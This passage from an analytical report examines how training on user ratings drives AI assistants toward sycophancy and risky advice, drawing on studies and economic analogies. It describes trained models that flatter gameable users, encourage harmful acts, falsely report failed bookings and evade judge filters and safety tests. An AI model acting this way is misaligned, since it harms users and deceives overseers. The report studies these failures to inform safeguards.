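The factor p × (1 − p) explains why training barely changes a model that almost never gives the bad answer. At a starting share of 0.1%, one round in the savings example adds about a third of a percentage point. Shapira and colleagues write that the factor effectively eliminates amplification when the model is confident in what it knows, whatever the user believes. That is right for a single round at moderate pressure, but the odds of a bad answer still grow by a factor of 4.48 each round, so the share reaches 8% after three rounds and 64% after five. Chance also matters in a real training run, because at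 the starting share a thousand sampled answers would contain only about one bad answer for the reward to reinforce.

Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule, except that it depends only on an answer's rank, not the size of its score. It multiplies an answer's probability by N × U^(N−1), where U is the fraction of the starting model's answers that score no higher. A reward model that scores every risky answer slightly higher than every careful one will therefore have the same effect as one that scores them much higher.

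### Tests on reward models and preference data

Shapira and colleagues tested these predictions on factual questions. Some prompts included a mistaken guess, such as the idea that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer by asking whether it was sure. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer. The proportion was similar for three reward models of quite different sizes, the largest with about 7 billion parameters.

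The researchers then used best-of-N selection on answers from another model. Drawing more candidates made the selected answer more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less likely on the rest. Part of this result is close to guaranteed, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. The result is still informative because a gap measured on one model's answers predicted how selection would affect another's. The second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it, though this compares only one pair of models.

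The 30 to 40% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. The agreeing and correcting answers were generated with different instructions, so they may also have differed in style. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have been responding to a more encouraging tone. In one of their sample prompts, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is nothing to correct. The figure also means that correction scored higher on most prompts, and on those prompts training on these reward models should make a model less sycophantic.

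Human preference data show the same unevenness. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded answers from three collections of human comparisons for how much they agreed with the user. The most common result was a tie, with both answers agreeing equally. In comparisons that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points for votes on Chatbot Arena and 1.5 for Community Alignment, which was collected from annotators in five countries. Many of the positive margins came from cases where the user was right, so agreeing was the better answer.

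Even for agreement, the direction in which training pushes a model depends on whose ratings the developer uses. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the margin was +23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Training on Chatbot Arena would therefore push a model toward endorsing such claims, while training on Community Alignment would push it slightly away. Higher stakes also had inconsistent effects, raising the margin on Chatbot Arena from 7.8 to 16.3 points but cutting it among the crowdworkers from 12.5 to 2.9.

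Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model, with 3 billion parameters, on scores from an AI judge. Some of the judge's grading rules emphasised a value such as supportiveness or empathy, and matching rules suppressed it. After 1,000 training steps, models trained on the emphasised rules agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those trained on the suppressed ones. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to make the judge favour sycophancy, and values picked at random moved the model in both directions. The result supports the prediction that a tilt in the reward shifts the model's behaviour. The change is much smaller than the jump from 20% to 53% in the savings example, which used invented numbers and training that ran to its optimum.

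### What happens over several rounds

The three-round calculation treats each round as a repeat of the one before. In a live product, the newly trained model writes the answers that users rate next, so each round changes the data used in the next.

The compounding has a solid theoretical basis. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a model trained in each round to imitate whichever of its own outputs users picked. They prove that when users choose from a large number of candidates, each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(reward) and rescales, so t rounds have the same effect as one round of reward training with the reward weighted t times as heavily. This process uses no explicit scores, so a developer who only copied well-liked conversations into the next training set, without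 building a reward model, should expect the same kind of drift.

If the model learns only from picked outputs, it eventually produces only the highest-scoring ones it could write at the start. Ferbach and colleagues show that mixing in data from a fixed source each round keeps the model within a bounded distance of that source. In the savings example, if half of each round's training data came from the original model, the share of risky answers would rise from 20% to 36%, 46% and 50% over three rounds, then level off at about 51%.

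Collecting new ratings every round can help with a different problem, errors in the reward model. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of training with a small language model, using a larger reward model to simulate a human rater. In each round, the latest model wrote new answers, the simulated rater compared them, and the researchers trained a new reward model on the comparisons. Keeping the comparisons from all rounds brought the reward models closer to the simulated rater, although the gains shrank after three rounds. Restarting from the original model each round was the most reliable approach. Runs that continued from the last model, as in the savings calculation, could not recover once the model had learned to exploit errors in the reward model.

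In that experiment, the simulated rater's judgement was correct by definition, so matching it more closely always improved the reward model. If users prefer risky answers, training on new ratings will make the reward model match that preference more closely.

New ratings may also contain less and less information about careful answers. Suppose 1,000 users rate an answer about savings in each round. Before any training, about 800 rate careful answers, and the measured gap has a margin of error of about 0.07. After three rounds, only about 43 rate careful answers, and the margin is about 0.15, as large as the gap. If users' tastes had shifted towards caution by then, the developer would have trouble noticing. These figures are calculated from the assumed drift, and none of the studies described here has measured this effect in a deployed assistant.

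Users' preferences may change too. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) extended the work of Ferbach and colleagues by letting preferences move a little toward the model's average output after each round. They prove that without outside data, an output with a large enough early lead takes over completely, while enough outside data leads to the same stable mixture wherever the process starts. In a test with an image generator, a simulated user who initially preferred aeroplanes raised the share of aeroplane images from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When 90% of each round's training data came from a balanced set of ordinary images, the shares of each kind of image stayed nearly even. Changing the speed at which preferences moved did not change the basic outcome, so the takeover mostly reflects repeated selection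 rather than the change in preferences. Because the users were simulated, the test can't show whether real people's preferences behave like this.

Evidence from people is partial, and some of it suggests that the ratings gap shrinks over time. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a four-week trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI every weekday. The researchers had adjusted some versions to seek a relationship with the user and others to avoid one. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Over the same weeks, participants became sadder when their conversations ended, which is one sign of attachment, and this sadness grew faster with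 the relationship-seeking versions.

As the gap narrows, the share of risky answers rises more slowly, but it starts to fall only when the gap becomes negative. If the gap in the savings example fell from 0.15 in the first round to 0.10 in the second and 0.05 in the third, the share would still reach 83%, compared with 96% for a constant gap.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial in which participants who discussed personal problems with a sycophantic AI felt more understood by it than others did by a neutral one. The difference widened over the sessions, even though neither AI remembered earlier conversations. By the end, the group using the sycophantic AI was also slightly less satisfied with its social life (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). In a separate experiment, 500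 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

These findings make it plausible that people come to expect affirmation. A direct test would have people rate the same careful answers before and after weeks of using a flattering assistant, but neither trial included one. The evidence for the loop is strongest that people rate affirming answers higher, as Cheng and colleagues found, and that training on a biased reward biases the model. There is much weaker evidence that the loop then changes what users reward.

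### When early losses teach caution

Learning from feedback can also produce too much caution. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. They showed that repeating what has worked can lead people and organisations to avoid risk, a tendency usually attributed to temperament or culture.

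Suppose a venture gains 10 half the time and loses 6 the other half, for an average gain of 2, while doing nothing gains 0. Half of those who try it lose the first time, and if they give up, they never find out that it gains on average. Those who win the first time may overestimate it, but they keep trying, and later losses correct their opinion. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell explains that such learners correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. He extends the argument to learners who just choose the disappointing option less often. This is closer to what happens in training, since the formula never reduces an answer's probability to zero.

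An assistant could become too cautious in this way if the losses from bold advice came before the rating and the gains came after it. For example, a programmer might ask how to fix a fault in an old program. The assistant recommends restructuring the program, which breaks several things that afternoon but saves weeks of work over the following year. The programmer gives a thumbs-down before the savings appear. Ratings like this would give bold answers a negative reward gap, so training would make them rarer and the developer would collect less and less evidence of their value. If the assistant had instead suggested a quick patch that worked at once but left a security hole, the same programmer might have given a thumbs-up.

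The direction of the drift therefore depends on which consequences users can see when they rate. If the share in the savings example had crashed in the minute or so before the user rated the answer, the immediate ratings would probably have favoured caution too. Even within one product, training could make an assistant too bold on some topics and too timid on others.

The correction that Denrell describes also fails when the harm comes after the rating. In his account, people who overrate a risky option keep choosing it, and their losses lower their opinion of it. An assistant that overrates the risky answer also keeps giving it, and many users may lose money by following it. But users rate the answer before they lose the money, so the losses don't lower its reward.

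## Where the comparison with bad money holds and where it fails

If a harmful answer keeps its good rating, training can make it more common while better answers disappear. This resembles Gresham's law, the maxim that bad money drives out good. But the maxim holds only under certain conditions, and ratings meet just some of them. An economic model of the used-car market fits ratings better in one important respect.

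### Coins with the same face value

Suppose a country's one-dollar coin contains 10 grams of silver, and its government introduces another that contains 9 grams. Shops must accept both at face value, and the mint will turn anyone's silver into new coins. A person can melt nine old coins, take the 90 grams of silver to the mint and receive ten new coins, a gain of one dollar. People therefore spend the light coins and melt, export or hoard the heavy ones. Dutu, Nosal and Rocheteau (2005) use an example with the same proportions in *The Tale of Gresham's Law*. They note that silver quarters quickly left circulation in the United States after a cheaper version replaced them in 1965.

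The profit from melting old coins depends on a fixed exchange rate. If shops could charge either one old coin or 1.11 new ones, nobody would gain by melting the old ones, and both kinds could stay in use. Mundell (1998), in *Uses and Abuses of Gresham's Law in the History of Money*, therefore restates the law as "cheap money drives out dear, if they exchange for the same price". Without that condition, he argues, good money usually displaces bad. The gold coins of the Italian city-states became international money because they were among the best available, and no ruler could force foreign merchants to take worse coins at the same value.

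Rolnick and Weber (1983) argue in *Gresham's Law or Gresham's Fallacy* that the maxim has too many exceptions to count as a law. They propose that good money usually stays in circulation at a premium, and disappears mainly when it is small change, for which charging a premium is too much trouble. Selgin replies in *Gresham's Law* that the law was meant only for cases where people face penalties for refusing bad money at face value, and that some of the supposed exceptions come from places where nobody enforced such penalties. Greenfield and Rockoff (1995) test both views on American history in *Gresham's Law in Nineteenth-Century America* and find that Gresham's law worked well while the rival view did not. The dispute has limited bearing on ratings, because on both accounts good money disappears only when something stops people from paying more for it.

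### Cars of unknown quality

In Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the owner of a used car knows whether it is a bad one, a "lemon", but buyers can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price.

To put his model into dollars, suppose used cars are worth anything from $0 to $20,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and every car is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of $10,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $5,000 to their owners and $7,500 to buyers, so buyers won't pay $10,000. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then won't sell either. At any price, the cars on offer are worth, on average, at most three-quarters of that price to buyers, so no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

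Akerlof compared this with Gresham's law and called the analogy instructive but incomplete. Bad cars and bad coins both drive out good ones by trading at the same price, but he presumed that buyers and sellers can both tell good coins from bad. Sometimes they can't. Dutu and colleagues describe a Belgian duchess in the 1390s whose mint copied a rival's coins with slightly less metal, and the rival's monetary officer complained that simple people could not tell them apart. When people can't recognise light coins, Gresham's law works much as Akerlof's model does.

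### What corresponds to what

In the comparison with ratings, the rating is the face value, the later consequences are the metal, and training is the circulation.

| | Coins | Used cars | Answers trained on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people exchange or reward them at | A face value set by law | One price for good and bad | Users' ratings |
| What that value leaves out | The silver content | The car's condition | Later consequences |
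| Who can see the difference in time | Usually both sides | The seller | Perhaps an expert, often not the user |
| Why the good kind disappears | Owners keep it for its silver | Owners won't sell it too cheaply | Training makes it less likely |

Akerlof's model better explains why ratings miss quality. Users give a risky answer a thumbs-up because they can't yet see how following it will hurt them, just as a buyer can't see a worn gearbox, and not because a law makes them. But Akerlof's model includes a seller who knows the quality, and training doesn't need one. An AI assistant can learn to recommend the gamble without any internal estimate of the harm, and its developer may not know about the harm either.

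A single thumbs-up resembles a coin with a fixed face value. A user who thinks a warning protected their savings can't give it two thumbs-up, so their rating counts the same as one for a pleasant chat. But training responds to average ratings, which can differ between answers. In the savings example, the risky answer's higher approval rate amounts to a premium.

Without that premium, training on the ratings would not drive out careful answers. Owners stop spending good coins and selling good cars when bad ones bring the same price, because they have better uses for the good ones. A careful answer has no owner who could put it to another use, so rating it the same as a risky one would not make it rarer. Therefore, as a reason to expect the drift toward risky answers calculated earlier, evidence that users merely fail to notice bad advice is weaker than evidence that they prefer it.

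Unlike good coins, careful answers also aren't hoarded. Mundell points out that people bring hoarded coins back out when the demand for money rises. Training leaves no such reserve of careful answers, because it changes the model that writes them. The closest equivalent is a saved copy of the earlier model, which helps only if the developer notices the problem and restores it.

Finally, one company decides how to train the assistant. A trader who wants to use heavy coins can't change the law, and one honest car dealer can't change what buyers expect from other dealers, but a developer can decide how much users' ratings count, or stop using them. The developer is more like Elizabeth I of England, who reduced the official value of the bad shillings her predecessors left. Selgin notes that such a change can bring good coin back into open circulation.

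### Advice from human advisers

Financial advisers have long had clients who can't easily judge their advice. For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent advisers trained auditors who posed as clients. Some asked about putting more money into sectors that had recently done well, some held a lot of their employer's shares, and others already had a sensible portfolio of cheap index funds, which track a market. The advisers did little to correct mistakes and often encouraged those that suited their own interests.

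In a 2025 talk, *Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs*, Schoar reported results from 456 visits to advisers in the Boston and New York areas. Advisers recommended actively managed funds, which charge higher fees, in 50% of visits and index funds in 10%. In an analysis of 204 visits, advisers were 40 percentage points more likely to discourage the client's existing strategy when the client held index funds than when the client was chasing past returns. Yet after 70% of all visits, the auditors said they would return to the adviser with their own money.

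This is what one would expect if customers can fail to reject bad advice, but it doesn't show that bad advice earns better ratings. The figures don't compare willingness to return after good and bad advice, and the auditors were trained for the task, unlike ordinary clients. The advisers also had fees to earn, which is different from wanting to please. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* offers another explanation, that many advisers recommend costly funds and frequent trading because they believe in them, and invest their own money in much the same way. If so, these advisers are unlike Akerlof's sellers, who know which cars are bad. An assistant trained on ratings could similarly give bad advice that sounds sincere, because nothing in its training distinguished pleasing answers from sound ones.

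A randomised trial by Schoar and Sun (2025), in a paper with the same title as the talk, gives a better idea of when people would prefer good advice. Participants watched a video that recommended either spreading money across cheap funds, the standard textbook advice, or picking shares and timing the market. They rated the advice higher when it matched what they already believed, consistent with the earlier evidence on agreement. But participants who knew more about finance favoured the textbook advice, gave the alternative poor ratings and mostly didn't change their minds after watching it. Both kinds of video strongly influenced participants who knew less, and Schoar said in the talk that this group rated all the advice similarly.

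Bad money also fails when people can recognize it and are free to refuse it. After the California gold rush, private mints competed to make gold coins, and people could tell which ones to trust and refuse the rest. According to Selgin, the better coins captured the market and the less reputable mints failed. Similarly, knowledgeable users could make careful answers more common by rating bad advice down. The users who most need good advice won't do this, because they can't tell it from bad advice.

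### Patients who want antibiotics

A doctor who refuses to prescribe an antibiotic for a cold is doing something like an AI assistant that gives a careful answer. Viruses cause most of these infections, so the drug usually doesn't help the patient, but it can cause side effects and help bacteria become resistant. *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) examined 47,695 video visits for colds and bronchitis that patients had rated immediately afterwards.

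| What the patient received | Visits rated five stars | Visits rated one star |
|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic | 97.7% | 0.1% |
| Another prescription, such as a cough medicine | 95.6% | 0.4% |
| No prescription | 92.4% | 2.4% |

After adjusting for the diagnosis, the length of the visit and other differences, the researchers found that the odds of a five-star rating were 2.56 times as high with an antibiotic as with no prescription. They doubt that the differences are meaningful, because all the ratings were high. That is reasonable for a doctor, but a small, consistent gap can matter when a system is trained on the ratings. If the antibiotic caused the whole gap of 5.3 percentage points, training at a β of 10 would multiply the odds of prescribing one by 1.7 in each round. The gap between an antibiotic and another prescription is only 2.1 points, which would multiply the odds by 1.2. Patients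 may therefore have been reacting partly to leaving with nothing, and a careful answer that offers some other help could lose much less in ratings.

Other studies find a weaker effect or none. In *Association of antibiotics with veteran visit satisfaction and antibiotic expectations*, American veterans who received an antibiotic had an average satisfaction score of 67.7, and those who did not averaged 66.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, a study of patients with coughs in several countries, found that patients who did not receive an antibiotic were less satisfied only if they had been hoping for one. That fits the savings question, where the user also hopes for a particular answer.

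The video doctors also show that people don't have to let ratings determine what they do. Their practice had trained them to explain why an antibiotic wasn't needed, and their prescribing rate for colds was almost 75% lower than published rates for telemedicine. Their ratings were still higher than those in earlier studies of similar services. Better explanations may have helped, though the study had no untrained group for comparison. These doctors also had guidelines and professional knowledge to weigh against their patients' wishes, while a model trained on ratings alone would have neither.

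### Models trained to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when training rewards a model for winning over an audience. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters, wrote sales pitches for electronics from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. A model wrote two versions of each item. Another language model then played 20 people, who each commented on the two versions and chose a favourite.

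One training method had the model imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. A second method did the same and also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. The researchers then compared each trained model with its original on new items, and used a stronger model to check the messages against their sources for false or harmful content. These are the results for the second method:

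| Task and model | Contests won against the original | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, a detail that wasn't in the product description. El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, but this was not enough to prevent such inventions. They also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Across both training methods and all five kinds of problem content, rates increased in 18 of 20 comparisons.

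Deception and success did not always rise together. Under the first training method, the share of Qwen's sales pitches with misrepresentation rose by 57%, from about 9 in 1,024 to about 15. This was the largest relative rise in the sales task, but Qwen won only 50.1% of contests. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. The trade-off is less neat in the detailed results than in the paper's abstract. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from one training method and the rise from the other. The "sales" were also choices between two pitches, with no option to decline to buy.

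The checks on false content seem fairly reliable. Human labels agreed with the model's on 18 of 20 examples of possible misrepresentation, but only 16 of 20 for unsafe encouragement. The researchers averaged three runs of the checking model, which reduces labelling errors but doesn't show how much the results would vary if they retrained the models. A second simulated audience, described by age, education and income instead of short biographies, produced similar increases for most kinds of content.

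The larger doubt is about the audience, because the simulated customers never received the watch case and had no product description to check the pitch against. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can use outside knowledge and penalize made-up claims, which might reduce the effect. Their experiment is good evidence that training on an audience's choices can increase falsehoods when the audience can't detect them. It is weaker evidence about competition between companies, because each model's draft competed only with another of its own drafts during training, and no careful rival lost customers or left the market.

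### Competition between providers

Akerlof's model fits competition between companies best. A provider that pays for expert reviews and long-term follow-ups has higher costs than one that doesn't. If users can't tell the two services apart, both can charge the same price, which puts the careful provider at a disadvantage even if users don't favor its competitor.

*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) uses a model of this kind to explain how cheap AI-generated work could displace work based on years of human learning. The model can be adapted to AI assistants, here with invented numbers. Suppose a month of careful advice is worth $30 to a user and a month of careless advice is worth $10, counting all the consequences. If half the services are careful and users can't tell which, they will pay up to the average value of $20, so a careful provider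 with costs of $18 survives. If cheaper, careless services enter until only 30% are careful, users will pay only $16. The careful provider then loses money on every customer and leaves, which lowers the average again.

Users could prevent this by checking the advice, but in Cao's model a check is worthwhile only if it costs less than the value of the difference multiplied by the chance that the check reveals it. In the example, a check that works half the time is worth at most $10 a month. For the savings question, where thousands of dollars may be at stake, an hour with an independent adviser could easily be worth paying for. But a user who has just received a confident yes may not realise there is anything to check.

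Institutions can change these incentives. Courts have punished lawyers for filing documents with AI-invented citations, and Cao argues that these penalties give lawyers a reason to check. Akerlof notes that merchants can profit by recognising good cars and guaranteeing their quality, and an AI company might likewise attract users with a record of sound advice. But it would need evidence that users trust, because their first impressions could favour a more agreeable rival, as in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. A buyer usually finds out within months that a car is a lemon, but someone who loses their savings to a bad investment may blame the market and keep trusting the assistant that recommended it.

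## Rehearsing the training on simulated users

A formula can predict that training will make risky answers more common, but not how those answers will read or whether a safeguard will stop them. A developer could find out by training an assistant on real users' ratings, but some users might follow its bad advice, and each round would have to wait for new ratings. Williams and colleagues rehearsed the training on simulated users because of the cost and ethical problems of using real ones.

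In a rehearsal, one language model plays the users and rates the answers of a second model, and researchers train the second model on those ratings. A third model usually checks the answers for harm. Because the researchers write the simulated users' instructions, they know which users are gameable and can repeat the training after changing only that. But the instructions also determine much of what the users reward. Researchers can therefore use a rehearsal to learn how biased ratings affect the second model, but not whether real users have that bias.

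### The training loop and its four settings

Williams and colleagues mainly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model held 160 conversations, and a simulated user rated its messages from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then updated the model with KTO, which needs only one label per example, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

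| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk: the user has a problem such as gambling or drinking | Support for what they want to do | Encourage it |
| Bookings: a booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Hearing of no errors | Report a successful booking, or put the user off the trip |
| Advice on actions: the user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Replies that follow a pleasant first experience | Leave out the drawbacks |
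| Politics: the question reveals the user's views | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Training could change the model's behavior drastically. Before training, the model had behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations. In one therapy conversation after training, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of selling medicine from work to pay for tickets. The model called the plan clever and suggested how to keep anyone from noticing.

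In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour, so the model's shift toward it was unsurprising. The speed of the shift is more informative, because KTO can only reinforce answers that the model writes, and the model's safety training had made harmful ones rare. The harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds. Small differences between mostly harmless answers were apparently enough to push the model toward it.

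### When the first experience is pleasant

The advice setting is closest to the savings question, because the user is undecided and asks what to do. It covers eight topics, including gambling, overspending, smoking and skipping medication. In one conversation, a user stressed by work asks whether online bingo is a safe way to relax.

After the assistant replies, another model estimates how likely the user is to try bingo. A random draw based on that estimate determines whether they do. The simulated user then tells the assistant what they decided and how it felt, and the assistant replies again. Simulated users who take the harmful step enjoy it at first. The rating instructions describe the user as emotional and likely to base ratings on feelings, so a good experience tends to raise the rating of the second reply.

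An example with invented numbers shows why this rewards leaving out drawbacks. Suppose users give the first reply a 6 whatever it contains, and give the second reply a 9 if they tried bingo and a 6 if they didn't. If the first reply mentions the drawbacks, 30% of users try bingo, and the average rating over both replies is 6.45. If it leaves them out, 70% try it, and the average is 7.05. The omission raises the average because it leads more users to try bingo, which improves their mood. Users aren't rewarding the omission itself and may never notice it.

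In the experiment, training greatly increased how often simulated users took the harmful step. A developer could miss this effect by collecting ratings only right after people read an answer, because both first replies in the example get a 6. An audit would also need ratings from later in the conversation, or from users who return after acting on the advice.

Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, because harmful actions do not usually lead to better ratings later. They respond that they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible circumstances, not to estimate how often it does. They also argue that a few users with good first experiences might be enough for it to emerge, since their therapy experiments showed that a model can single out a small group.

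The first part is fair, but the second is weaker because they tested targeting only in therapy talk. To target users in the advice setting, a model would have to predict who will enjoy the harmful step, which may be harder than recognising who wants encouragement. The result also depends on how many people regret the step straight away. In the bingo example, if half of those who tried it lost money that evening and gave the second reply a 3, the advantage of leaving out the drawbacks would disappear. Smoking and overspending probably fit the setup better than gambling, because the pleasure reliably comes first. A share purchase could gain or lose value in the first week.

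### Finding the users who reward bad advice

To test whether the assistant would target particular users, Williams and colleagues mixed two kinds of user in the therapy setting. Gameable users gave high ratings to answers that supported, say, their overspending, while the others wanted the assistant to talk them out of it. The assistant also received notes describing gameable users as easily led and the others as independent. It learned to target gameable users even when they made up only 2% of users, and the effect showed little sign of weakening as their share fell.

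The model still learned to do this without the telling notes. In follow-up runs with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the researchers replaced the descriptions with a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" had prompted some caution. When the researchers dropped the notes and made the two groups' messages hard to tell apart, the model struggled to separate the groups after one message but did so easily after two. When both groups opened with identical messages, it had to rely on the rest of the conversation and made more mistakes. Its conversations were harmful for 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others. An assistant that remembers past conversations would have far more information for telling users apart.

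A model that can't tell users apart has to respond to their average preference. In the earlier example, the reward gap was +0.30 for one group and −0.05 for the other, so training such a model makes risky answers more common only when the first group makes up more than one in seven users.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, tested the case where the model can't tell. They used an existing method for training empathetic chatbots, in which simulated users' emotional reactions serve as the reward. In the method's standard set of users, 24.6% privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers varied this share from 0 to 50%, trained a 7-billion-parameter model, and tested it on 1,000 posts from an online community that judges who is at fault in a dispute, half of them written by people the community had blamed.

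For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users, the model cleared blamed posters of any fault 3 to 4 points more often. Without such users, the rate hardly changed, from 34% before training to between 34 and 36% after. The model also sided more often with posters who were not at fault and distinguished the two groups at least as well as before, so it had become more willing to side with posters in general. Asking for honesty made little difference, as the rate rose by 11 points for blamed posters who asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong and by 13 points for those who made no request.

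When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model behaved more like the one in the therapy experiments. It sided with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other users. Real products probably lie between these cases, since users rarely say they want validation but often show it as they talk. For the savings question, a developer should therefore check whether the assistant encourages hopeful users more than others, and whether it has become more encouraging to everyone.

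### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of user feedback while preventing the harm. They first added standard safety data to every round of training, drawn from two public collections of human judgements about which answers are safer or more helpful. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the mix. One likely reason is that general examples of good conduct don't contradict behaviour that appears only with certain users.

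They also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. They tried four versions:

- a plain instruction to flag harmful answers
- a long list of principles to check answers against
- a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off
- the plain instruction again, but with the flagged conversations used as bad examples instead of being discarded

Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and combining their advantages did not work reliably.

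The filters failed in two ways. In the bookings and advice settings, the judge missed much of the harm because it was subtle. An answer that omits the drawbacks of smoking contains nothing obviously wrong. In therapy talk and politics, the judge removed most of the bad conversations, but the model still became harmful. It had trained only on borderline cases that the judge had passed, and the higher-rated ones evidently still pushed it toward more encouragement.

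In the bookings setting, filtering stopped the model from inventing successful bookings, but the model then learned to discourage users from booking at all, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The researchers had told the judge that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them counted as deception, but it still let these conversations through. The new behaviour may be worse in one respect, since a traveller will eventually discover a false booking but may never suspect the advice to stay at home. Developers who test a filter should therefore check what replaces the filtered behaviour, as well as whether the original behaviour has stopped.

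### Tests that missed the change

Public safety tests mostly failed to detect the harmful models. Williams and colleagues used two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The sycophancy tests check whether a model changes its answer to suit a user's guess, or praises work more when the user likes it. Scores often barely changed after training, and with 2% gameable users they matched the original model's. Adding safety data improved the scores of therapy models that were still harmful, so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the safeguard was working.

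The harmful behaviour carried over from training to new topics within a setting and sometimes to other settings. For example, a model trained only on advice also lied about bookings. The tests probably missed this behaviour because their questions didn't resemble the conversations in which harmful answers had earned good ratings, or sound like the users who gave those ratings.

Zhang and colleagues also found that sycophancy tests can miss the effects of this training. On standard sycophancy questions, their trained Qwen models scored within about 4 points of the original, even though their endorsement of blamed posters rose by 6 to 25 points. A measure of validation did not rise either, because it also counted warm answers that told posters they were at fault.

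Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check. When Williams and colleagues asked a trained therapy model to write out its reasons before answering, it nearly always presented harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme case, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user, yet only one of 20 answers advised against taking it. Such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but someone who trusted it would have been falsely reassured.

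### Do larger models resist?

Williams and colleagues repeated the training on three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and problematic behaviour rose substantially in these too. The researchers had tuned this training less, so they regard the results as a lower bound.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) compared 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in adapted versions of the therapy, advice and politics settings. Half of the users were gameable. The model drafted five answers to each request and training reinforced the better-rated ones, so training could build only on answers the model tended to give to that request. The researchers measured how much more harmful each model became with gameable users than with the rest.

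Larger models showed less of this harm in therapy talk (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size), but more in the advice setting (+0.81) and in politics (+0.72). To find out why, the researchers changed the advice setting step by step. Describing the chatbot as a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and harm. Larger models were safer, much as in therapy talk, only when the researchers also stated which users were vulnerable and removed differences in writing style. The larger models apparently made better use of explicit reasons for caution, but were also better at detecting from a message's wording that a user wanted approval.

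The savings question is closer to the advice setting than the therapy one, because users typically ask a general assistant and don't mention being easily led. A developer can't assume that a more capable model will handle it better. But 11 models is a small sample, all far smaller than today's leading assistants, and the trend may not continue at that scale.

At the start of training, Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all showed no difference in behavior between gameable and other users. The 4-billion-parameter model stayed that way for the first half of training, then changed sharply and ended up worse than the two smaller models in its family. A clean result at the start of a rehearsal, or from a short one, is therefore weak evidence of safety. Most public safety tests did not predict which models would go wrong, though a sycophancy test predicted this well in the advice setting.

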